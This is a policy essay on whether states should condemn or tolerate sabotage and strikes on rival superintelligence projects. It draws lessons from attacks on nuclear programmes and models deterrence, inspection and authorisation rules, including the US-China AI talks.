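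### What makes a state attack

Four episodes are too few to show what usually leads a state to attack. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that a state was more likely to do either if it had fought the other country before, if that country was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests diverged. Neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of condemnation seemed to make much difference.

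Other researchers later reran the same code on the same data and got the same estimate for earlier violent conflict. This confirms the calculation, but not the judgements about which plans were serious enough to count.

A norm against strikes would do little to weaken A's threat if governments ignored condemnation, but Fuhrmann's later survey of the cases includes two in which condemnation seems to have mattered. These are Bush's refusal to bomb Syria and India's decision in the 1980s not to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Indira Gandhi approved a plan, but the government called it off at the last minute, and Indian officials said they had feared international condemnation.

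The statistics need not conflict with these cases. A study that counts attacks leaders seriously considered together with attacks they carried out can miss restraint that takes effect only at the end, as when a leader plans an attack and then abandons it for fear of condemnation. Indian officials may also have found it easier to mention foreign opinion than their fear of war with Pakistan, which was considering attacks on India's nuclear sites too.

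Research published by the Rising Powers Initiative found that a state's risk of attack rises as it gets closer to a nuclear weapon and drops sharply once it has one. A government that knew this would hide its project and hurry to finish it. B would have the same incentive if it expected superintelligence to protect it from attack.

### Did the norm against acquisition excuse the strikes?

Governments seem to have judged the strikes partly by what the target had done. Iraq was in good standing with the IAEA, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack on it. Few leaders defended Syria, which had hidden a reactor. The IAEA had just formally found Iran in breach of its obligations, and the G7 sided with Israel. We would expect this pattern if the norm against acquisition made strikes easier to excuse.

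However, the attackers did not rely on the norm directly. Israel could not credibly claim to enforce a treaty it had refused to join, and the United States appealed to self-defence. The norm helped them by making their fear look reasonable. A norm against superintelligence bids might help A in the same way.

Power explains why the attackers suffered so little. The United States could veto any UN sanctions on Israel or itself, and no other country was willing to punish either of them severely. Power explains less of the difference between the reactions in 1981 and 2007, because both times Israel had American protection and attacked a weaker Arab state. Other governments' interests may explain more. In 1981 Washington was trying to keep moderate Arab governments on its side, while in 2007 Syria had few influential friends.

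It is hard to tell whether the later strikes drew a milder response because the targets had breached their obligations or because they were isolated, since both were true of Syria and Iran. A strike on a popular country that had cheated, or on an isolated one that had not, would be a better test. The evidence suggests that a target's breach affects whether other governments condemn an attack more than whether they punish it. That effect might still be enough for A if its leaders fear disgrace and B has no powerful allies.

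### What the strikes did to the norm against acquisition

The strikes may have strengthened the norm against seeking nuclear weapons by showing that a nuclear programme can lead to ruinous losses. Iran had not visibly rebuilt its damaged sites more than a year later, and it continued to say that its programme was peaceful. If it thought the norm no longer mattered, it could have announced that it needed a bomb to prevent further attacks. Finnemore and Sikkink would count Iran's denials that it wanted a bomb as evidence that the norm survives.

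The damage to inspections is easier to see. After Osirak, the IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, said that Israel had also attacked the agency's safeguards. Countries accept inspectors partly to reassure their rivals, so they have less reason to do so if their rivals may bomb them anyway. Iraq had accepted inspectors before Israel destroyed its reactor. Iran's case is less clear, since it had enriched uranium far beyond what an ordinary power station needs and the IAEA had found it in breach. But its enemies still bombed its inspected sites first.

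At a Security Council meeting in October 2026, Iran had to answer for breaking the rules, while the countries that had bombed it did not. Britain, France and the United States insisted that Iran restore full cooperation with the IAEA. Russia and China opposed the meeting. The nonproliferation norm still had powerful supporters, but the strikes had left them unable to verify whether Iran was obeying it.

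A similar loss would do more harm to a norm against superintelligence bids. The IAEA had decades of experience and detailed records of Iran's uranium before its inspectors left. If A sabotaged B's data centre soon after the first AI inspections began, inspectors would have no comparable records, and other countries might refuse to let them in.

### The agreement between India and Pakistan

In December 1988 India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations or to help anyone else do so. Their agreement was workable partly because it had only two parties, each with facilities the other could attack. They also exchange lists of the protected sites every January, so neither can easily claim to have bombed one by mistake.

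The agreement does not try to enforce nonproliferation. Neither country had joined the NPT, and neither had to prove that its sites were peaceful or decide whether the other was entitled to a bomb. This avoided the question most likely to divide them, but the agreement therefore also protected weapons work. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998. A similar agreement on data centres would be easy to interpret, but it would protect a superintelligence bid at any listed site.

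### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Governments had evidence from inspectors when they judged the strikes on Iraq and Iran. No comparable inspectors could tell them whether B was making a superintelligence bid, so they would have to rely heavily on A's word. B would also have a better answer to the accusation than Iran did, because Iran had accepted obligations under the NPT, while no country has promised not to build superintelligence.

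Nuclear programmes are also easier to recognise than superintelligence bids. A bomb needs a known quantity of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh. Even so, the Israeli estimate of what Osirak could produce was eight times the CIA's. Estimates of how close an AI project is to superintelligence would probably differ more, because nobody knows what to measure.

The targets were also much weaker than their attackers. Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility, and Fuhrmann notes that neither was about to build a bomb. States have been more cautious with stronger rivals. Kennedy's advisers considered using tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs against China's programme, and the Soviet Union seriously considered bombing China's nuclear sites in 1969, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union attacked. Fuhrmann says the United States held back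 partly because of the military consequences it expected.

China and the United States are much better able to retaliate than Iraq or Syria was. An airstrike by one on the other's most advanced AI project would therefore resemble the attacks that Kennedy and the Soviet leaders decided against more than the raid on Osirak. Covert sabotage would carry less risk of war, and a more relevant precedent for it is Israel's campaign against Iraq before the raid. After two years of damaging equipment and possibly murdering engineers, Israel still believed in 1981 that it had to bomb the reactor.

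## Rules that would try to keep both norms

Governments could tolerate covert sabotage of AI projects, similar to Israel's early measures against Iraq's reactor, while condemning air raids. They could also forbid attacks on only some data centres, or let A attack only with other states' permission. Any of these rules would keep part of the norm against strikes and part of the threat that a norm against bids is meant to justify. A compromise is possible because the two norms do not always conflict. If A attacks a project that was never a bid, it violates the norm against strikes and gives B less reason to obey the norm against bids.

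### What mistaken strikes do to the threat

In the earlier model, A leaves B alone if B holds back, so holding back is worth 30 to B. If A is very willing to act (q = 0.9), a bid is worth 22.4, so B holds back. But A may mistake an ordinary commercial project for a bid. If A wrecks a compliant project 30 per cent of the time and B then loses everything, holding back is worth 0.7 × 30 = 21. B now does better to bid, even though A is as able and willing to stop a bid as before.

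The risk to a compliant B depends partly on A's willingness to act. Let f be the probability that A mistakes a compliant project for a bid. A then acts with probability q and succeeds with probability s, so B holds back if

(1 − f·q·s)·W ≥ (1 − d·q·s)·V − C

If q is 0.9, s is 0.8 and f is about 0.42, B loses a compliant project 30 per cent of the time. With this many mistakes, the willingness A needs to deter B rises from 78 to 93 per cent.

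A could reach that figure by becoming more aggressive. If A were certain to act, a bid would be worth 16 to B and holding back would be worth 20, so B would comply. But A would then destroy one compliant project in three, and other governments would be unlikely to accept this as enforcement. A could instead promise to spare projects that had proved their innocence. If this cut the rate of mistaken destruction to 5 per cent, holding back would be worth 28.5 and B would have no reason to bid.

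A limited norm against strikes, covering both cyber sabotage and physical attack, could therefore strengthen the threat against bids. This works only if inspectors can recognise a bid, because A has promised to rely on them. If they caught 60 per cent of bids, compared with the 80 per cent A's own spies had caught, a bid would be worth 36.8 to B. Inspectors would have to catch a little over 70 per cent to deter B.

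| Assumptions | Value of a bid | Value of holding back | Does B bid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A never attacks a compliant project | 22.4 | 30 | No |
| A wrecks a compliant project 30% of the time | 22.4 | 21 | Yes |
| A is as easily confused, but certain to act (q = 1) | 16 | 20 | No |
| A spares inspected projects and wrecks 5% by mistake | 22.4 | 28.5 | No |
| The same, but inspectors catch only 60% of bids | 36.8 | 28.5 | Yes |

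Nobody knows the real error rate, and B would act on its own guess. The severity of the attack also matters. If a mistaken attack took away only half of what B gained by holding back, restraint would be worth 25.5 at a 30 per cent error rate, and B would still comply. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's advice to begin with mild measures.

Governments could limit strikes in at least four ways, which differ in how much somebody has to know before the rule can work.

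| Rule | What it forbids | What A can still threaten | What somebody must find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by means | Physical attack | Cyber sabotage | Who caused the damage |
| Conditional protection | Any attack on a declared, inspected project | Attack on a hidden project or a recursion | Where the chips are and what the AI systems are doing |
| Shared authorisation | Any attack without a group's permission | Attack with permission | Whether the evidence shows a bid |
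| Deliberate ambiguity | Attack in ordinary circumstances | Attack as a last resort | Whether A has any other way to stop the bid |

### Condemning bombs and tolerating hackers

If governments stigmatised only physical attack, A and B could shut down each other's cooling systems by cyberattack without disgrace, but neither could bomb a data centre or the power plant that supplies it. Schelling's observations about conspicuous limits suggest that such a rule could take hold.

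But to deter B by itself, cyber sabotage would have to end a detected bid about 70 per cent of the time, with the model's starting values and q at 0.9. Hendrycks and colleagues list the preparation of cyberattacks on data centres as a "tame" problem, meaning one with clear boundaries and a clear test of success. That description suits a data centre whose defences stay the same, but B's engineers would keep changing theirs. Because B would no longer have to fear missiles, it could spend its whole protection budget on keeping out hackers and disloyal staff. It could also separate the cooling controls from outside networks and keep copies of its models elsewhere, and the rules would allow all these measures.

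A would be more likely than B to cheat. It could send an agent to start a fire and let B blame faulty wiring. An attack can be both covert and physical, as Israel's explosions in France were, so governments that tolerated all covert attacks would be tolerating bombings as long as nobody saw who planted the bombs. If they tolerated any attack carried out by computer, A could burn down a building by overloading its batteries. The clearest version of the rule would forbid explosives and missiles however they were delivered, and would treat a hack that killed people or destroyed a building as a physical attack.

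A's leaders would be most tempted to break the rule if hacking had failed and they thought they had only one chance left. Israel was in a similar position in 1981, when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and another government that believed its survival was at stake would probably do the same. Restraint would weaken much further if the countries were already at war over something else, as it did in the Gulf and in Ukraine. The rule would therefore do more to prevent bombing motivated by annoyance or greed than bombing motivated by terror.

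This rule needs less verification than the other formal rules, because nobody has to decide whether B was making a bid. Investigators only have to establish who caused the damage. They can usually trace a missile, but they would find it much harder to tell sabotage of a cooling system from an accident, and a mistaken accusation could bring retaliation for an attack that never happened.

### Immunity for inspected projects

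Under conditional protection, B would declare its large data centres and admit inspectors, and A would promise not to hack or bomb them. A hidden project would have no protection, and a declared data centre would lose it if B started an intelligence recursion there. By contrast, India and Pakistan have agreed not to attack any nuclear site on each other's lists, whatever goes on inside.

Hospitals have this kind of protection in war. Under the Geneva Conventions, a hospital that soldiers use to harm the enemy loses its protection only after the attacker has given a warning, normally with a reasonable time limit, and the defenders have ignored it. A similar warning rule would suit the opening case. If B had declared the data centre, A would have to take its suspicion of a recursion to the inspectors and give B a chance to stop. If the inspectors confirmed the recursion and B refused to stop,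 A could shut down the cooling. If B had not declared the site, A could act at once. B would know in advance how to stay safe, which it cannot learn from ordinary threats of sabotage.

Scher and colleagues describe many of the necessary measures as part of their own, stricter agreement. Governments would find existing chips by combining records of sales, mandatory reports, intelligence, measurements of power use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would do some of the inspectors' work, such as checking whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that member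 states would still have to develop those mechanisms.

Even if the mechanisms worked perfectly, they could miss a recursion. Using ten thousand copies of a finished model counts as running an existing model, whether the copies are doing AI research or answering customers' questions. To tell the two uses apart, inspectors would have to see what the copies were working on, which is what B most wants to keep secret. Scher and colleagues would add several other kinds of verification to chip monitoring. A rule that permits ordinary research and forbids only recursion would need even closer inspection, because inspectors would have to judge how much of the work people were still doing.

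B's most obvious way to cheat is to show inspectors an innocent data centre and run the bid somewhere else. Jafar recommended something similar to Saddam Hussein after Osirak. A complete count of chips would make this difficult, but the count depends on a few companies making nearly all of them. China is trying to build its own chip industry, and the more it succeeds, the fewer of its chips will appear in foreign sales records. A could also cheat by using the inspections to steal B's methods or plan an attack, or by announcing without good evidence that B had lost its immunity.

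No inspections of this kind exist between the United States and China, and neither side is eager for them. In September 2026 President Trump claimed that the United States led by at least a year. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wants the two countries to exchange safety information and methods for evaluating models. But she warned that China would not accept reviews or compliance frameworks that the United States alone had defined, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article on AI safety in China.

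A country with the best AI projects has the most to lose from sabotage, and in return for accepting inspection, it would get a promise of safety. Trump's objection overlooks this benefit. Whether this is a good deal depends on how much inspectors would learn that their own country could copy, and on whether anyone would keep the promise. Iran's experience gives B good reason to doubt that anyone would.

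B may also want more than safety from attack. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the American government tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. A Chinese company that opened its data centres and still could not get chips might consider immunity from attack a small reward.

### Asking a group for permission

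A would be a more convincing enforcer if someone else had to approve its attacks. Under shared authorisation, A could prepare to sabotage B but could act only after an agreed body or coalition had approved. Attacking without approval would be an offence even if B was guilty. In the opening case, A would have to present its evidence before its hackers interfered with the cooling system.

If the accused state is a member of the body and decisions must be unanimous, it can block any decision against it. On a council of two, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, excluding the accused state from the vote would leave the other member to decide alone. A useful body therefore needs members who are not party to the dispute.

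Each additional veto weakens the threat. If each member is 90 per cent likely to approve action against a real bid, and they decide independently, two members will both approve 81 per cent of the time, which is just enough to deter B in the base model. Three members will all approve only 73 per cent of the time, and B bids. A majority vote among the same three would approve action 97 per cent of the time. Real votes would not be independent, because allies tend to vote together and B could threaten undecided members.

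Requiring agreement also protects compliant projects. If each of two states had a 42 per cent chance of mistaking such a project for a bid, both would make the mistake about 17 per cent of the time, again assuming that they judged independently. But if both relied on the same American satellite photographs, the second state's judgement would add little.

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would have several states deter together. A coalition that excludes the accused state avoids its veto, but that state will then probably see the coalition as a hostile alliance. Existing groups are already divided this way. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* describes Pax Silica, an American-led group of 26 signatories that wants to secure AI supply chains and depend less on China. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has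 grown to 37 members, including Russia. Neither group claims any authority over sabotage, and Pax Silica is only a non-binding declaration. If Pax Silica did approve an attack on a Chinese project, Beijing would see it as an American attack in which the other 25 signatories were complicit.

Countries with ties to both sides would be more persuasive judges. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and Singapore wants its systems to work with American and Chinese AI. But such countries keep those ties to avoid choosing a side, and a vote to disable a superpower's most valuable project would force them to choose. A body that decides on attacks also has to consider both legitimacy and speed. Cai argues that global AI governance must include developing countries, while Scher and colleagues want few states to control changes to their agreement so that it can respond quickly.

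Such a rule would also have to protect secrets. The more officials A tells about the flaw in B's cooling system, the more likely B is to hear about it and fix it. Members could approve an attack without learning the method, but they would still have to examine the evidence of a superintelligence bid, which might expose A's sources.

If A cheated, it would most likely attack without asking for authorisation and then deny it. A rule that makes open enforcement slow and uncertain would increase the temptation to do this. States have also bypassed authorising bodies openly, as NATO did when it bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the UN Security Council's approval because it expected a Russian veto. Shared authorisation would probably deter small and medium-sized states from attacking on their own much more than it would deter the United States or China.

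### Condemning strikes without renouncing them

A government could also, immediately and on its own, condemn both cyber and missile attacks on AI facilities while declining to say what it would do if its survival were at stake. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice similarly left open whether a state could lawfully use them if its survival were at stake.

The condemnation would make it awkward to attack a rival's data centres for profit or in anger. The unspoken exception would preserve some of the threat against a bid, but how much would depend on how B interpreted it. If B's leaders thought that A meant to keep a last resort (q = 0.9), they would hold back. If they took the silence for diplomatic habit (q = 0.5), they would bid. A would be relying on B to read the same statement as both a sincere condemnation and a sincere threat.

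The policy would settle very little in the opening case. A's lawyers would call the attack on the cooling system a last resort because the recursion was about to start. B would quote A's own condemnation of such attacks. Nobody would have agreed beforehand on what A had to try first or what B had to stop. A state that wanted to cheat would only have to call its situation desperate, much as Iran and Russia called their targets military.

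Ambiguity also does not solve the problem of mistakes. B cannot earn protection by complying, because A has never told it what compliance means. The policy makes most sense before inspections are possible, when a precise promise would either protect a hidden bid or collapse in the first crisis. It requires no formal verification, but A's leaders would still have to judge for themselves whether a bid was real and whether talks could stop it.

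### What the American and Chinese talks produced

The obvious place to negotiate any of these rules is the AI dialogue between the United States and China, which Trump and Xi agreed to in May 2026 after two years without formal talks on AI risks. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said at the time that the aim was to keep powerful models from non-state actors. The first talks took place in September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House promised a further exchange by November and a channel for reporting incidents.

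Shortly before the November summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The main result he announced afterwards was instead that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

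The agreement is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks. In the Chinese account, reported in The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, a broader aim that commits nobody to anything specific. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and that they have yet to decide which operations count as major. These accounts mention no promise about sabotage, no inspections of data centres and no limit on superintelligence bids. They also don't make clear whether the exchange on testing took place.

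The incident channel could still help with mistakes. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned in May that one side might misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese data centre by accident, a prompt call from Washington might prevent a reprisal. The channel would be less useful after real sabotage, because A would deny it.

The promised exchange on testing could be more valuable in the long run. If two governments measure models the same way, they can at least argue about the same numbers when one accuses the other of a bid for superintelligence. Xiao also recommends talks about terminology and joint or parallel exercises, which would both help officials learn what the other side would treat as an attack or a bid.

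The Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence" because Trump thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. By that usage, every chatbot company is working on superintelligence, and a norm against superintelligence bids would apply to the whole industry. Negotiators who wanted a narrower rule would have to find another word for what it forbids. Trump also told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

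### Which rules could come first

The order matters because either norm can do harm if governments adopt it too long before the other. If they condemned every attack on AI facilities before anyone could inspect the facilities, they would protect hidden superintelligence bids along with hospitals' computers. If they condemned bids first, A would have an excuse to attack before anyone could check its accusation.

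Governments could begin by condemning peacetime bombing of data centres, because this requires no judgement about what the AI inside is doing. They would give up little of their current threat, since Delaney considers such an attack already far outside what states accept. A government worried about a sudden bid for superintelligence could condemn such attacks but stay ambiguous about what it would do as a last resort until inspections were ready.

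Immunity from cyber sabotage could then spread one data centre at a time. B would open a site that mainly serves customers, where inspectors would see fewer research secrets, and A would promise to keep its hackers out. A would open a similar site in return. No site would gain immunity before inspectors could look inside it. Sites doing frontier research would probably come last, although they matter most. By then, inspectors would have some experience and a record of having kept other companies' secrets.

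Governments would have to agree, before the first accusation, on who can declare that a project has lost its immunity, because afterwards each would know which procedure favoured it. Two states that do not trust each other might accept nothing stronger than a panel of outside experts that could publish findings but not order attacks. A would still make the final decision, but other governments would have better evidence than A's word.

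The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons gives some hope for a gradual approach. It came out of a single round of talks on AI earlier that year. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, wants to add detailed procedures to it and bring in other nuclear powers. But the agreement didn't require either government to reveal anything or give up a project, and inspections would require both. Governments may move from such an agreement to inspections much more slowly than AI advances.

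Scher and colleagues also propose building up their agreement in stages, and they warn that delay makes verification harder because chips may spread to more places, more companies may learn to make them, and AI systems may speed up their own improvement. An agreement between only the United States and China would not last indefinitely, since they estimate that the next closest competitor would catch up within a couple of years. Trump refuses to open American projects because he thinks his country is far ahead, so he or a successor might become more willing if the lead shrank. But by then inspectors would have more sites to find, and both governments would have less time to learn whether the inspections worked.
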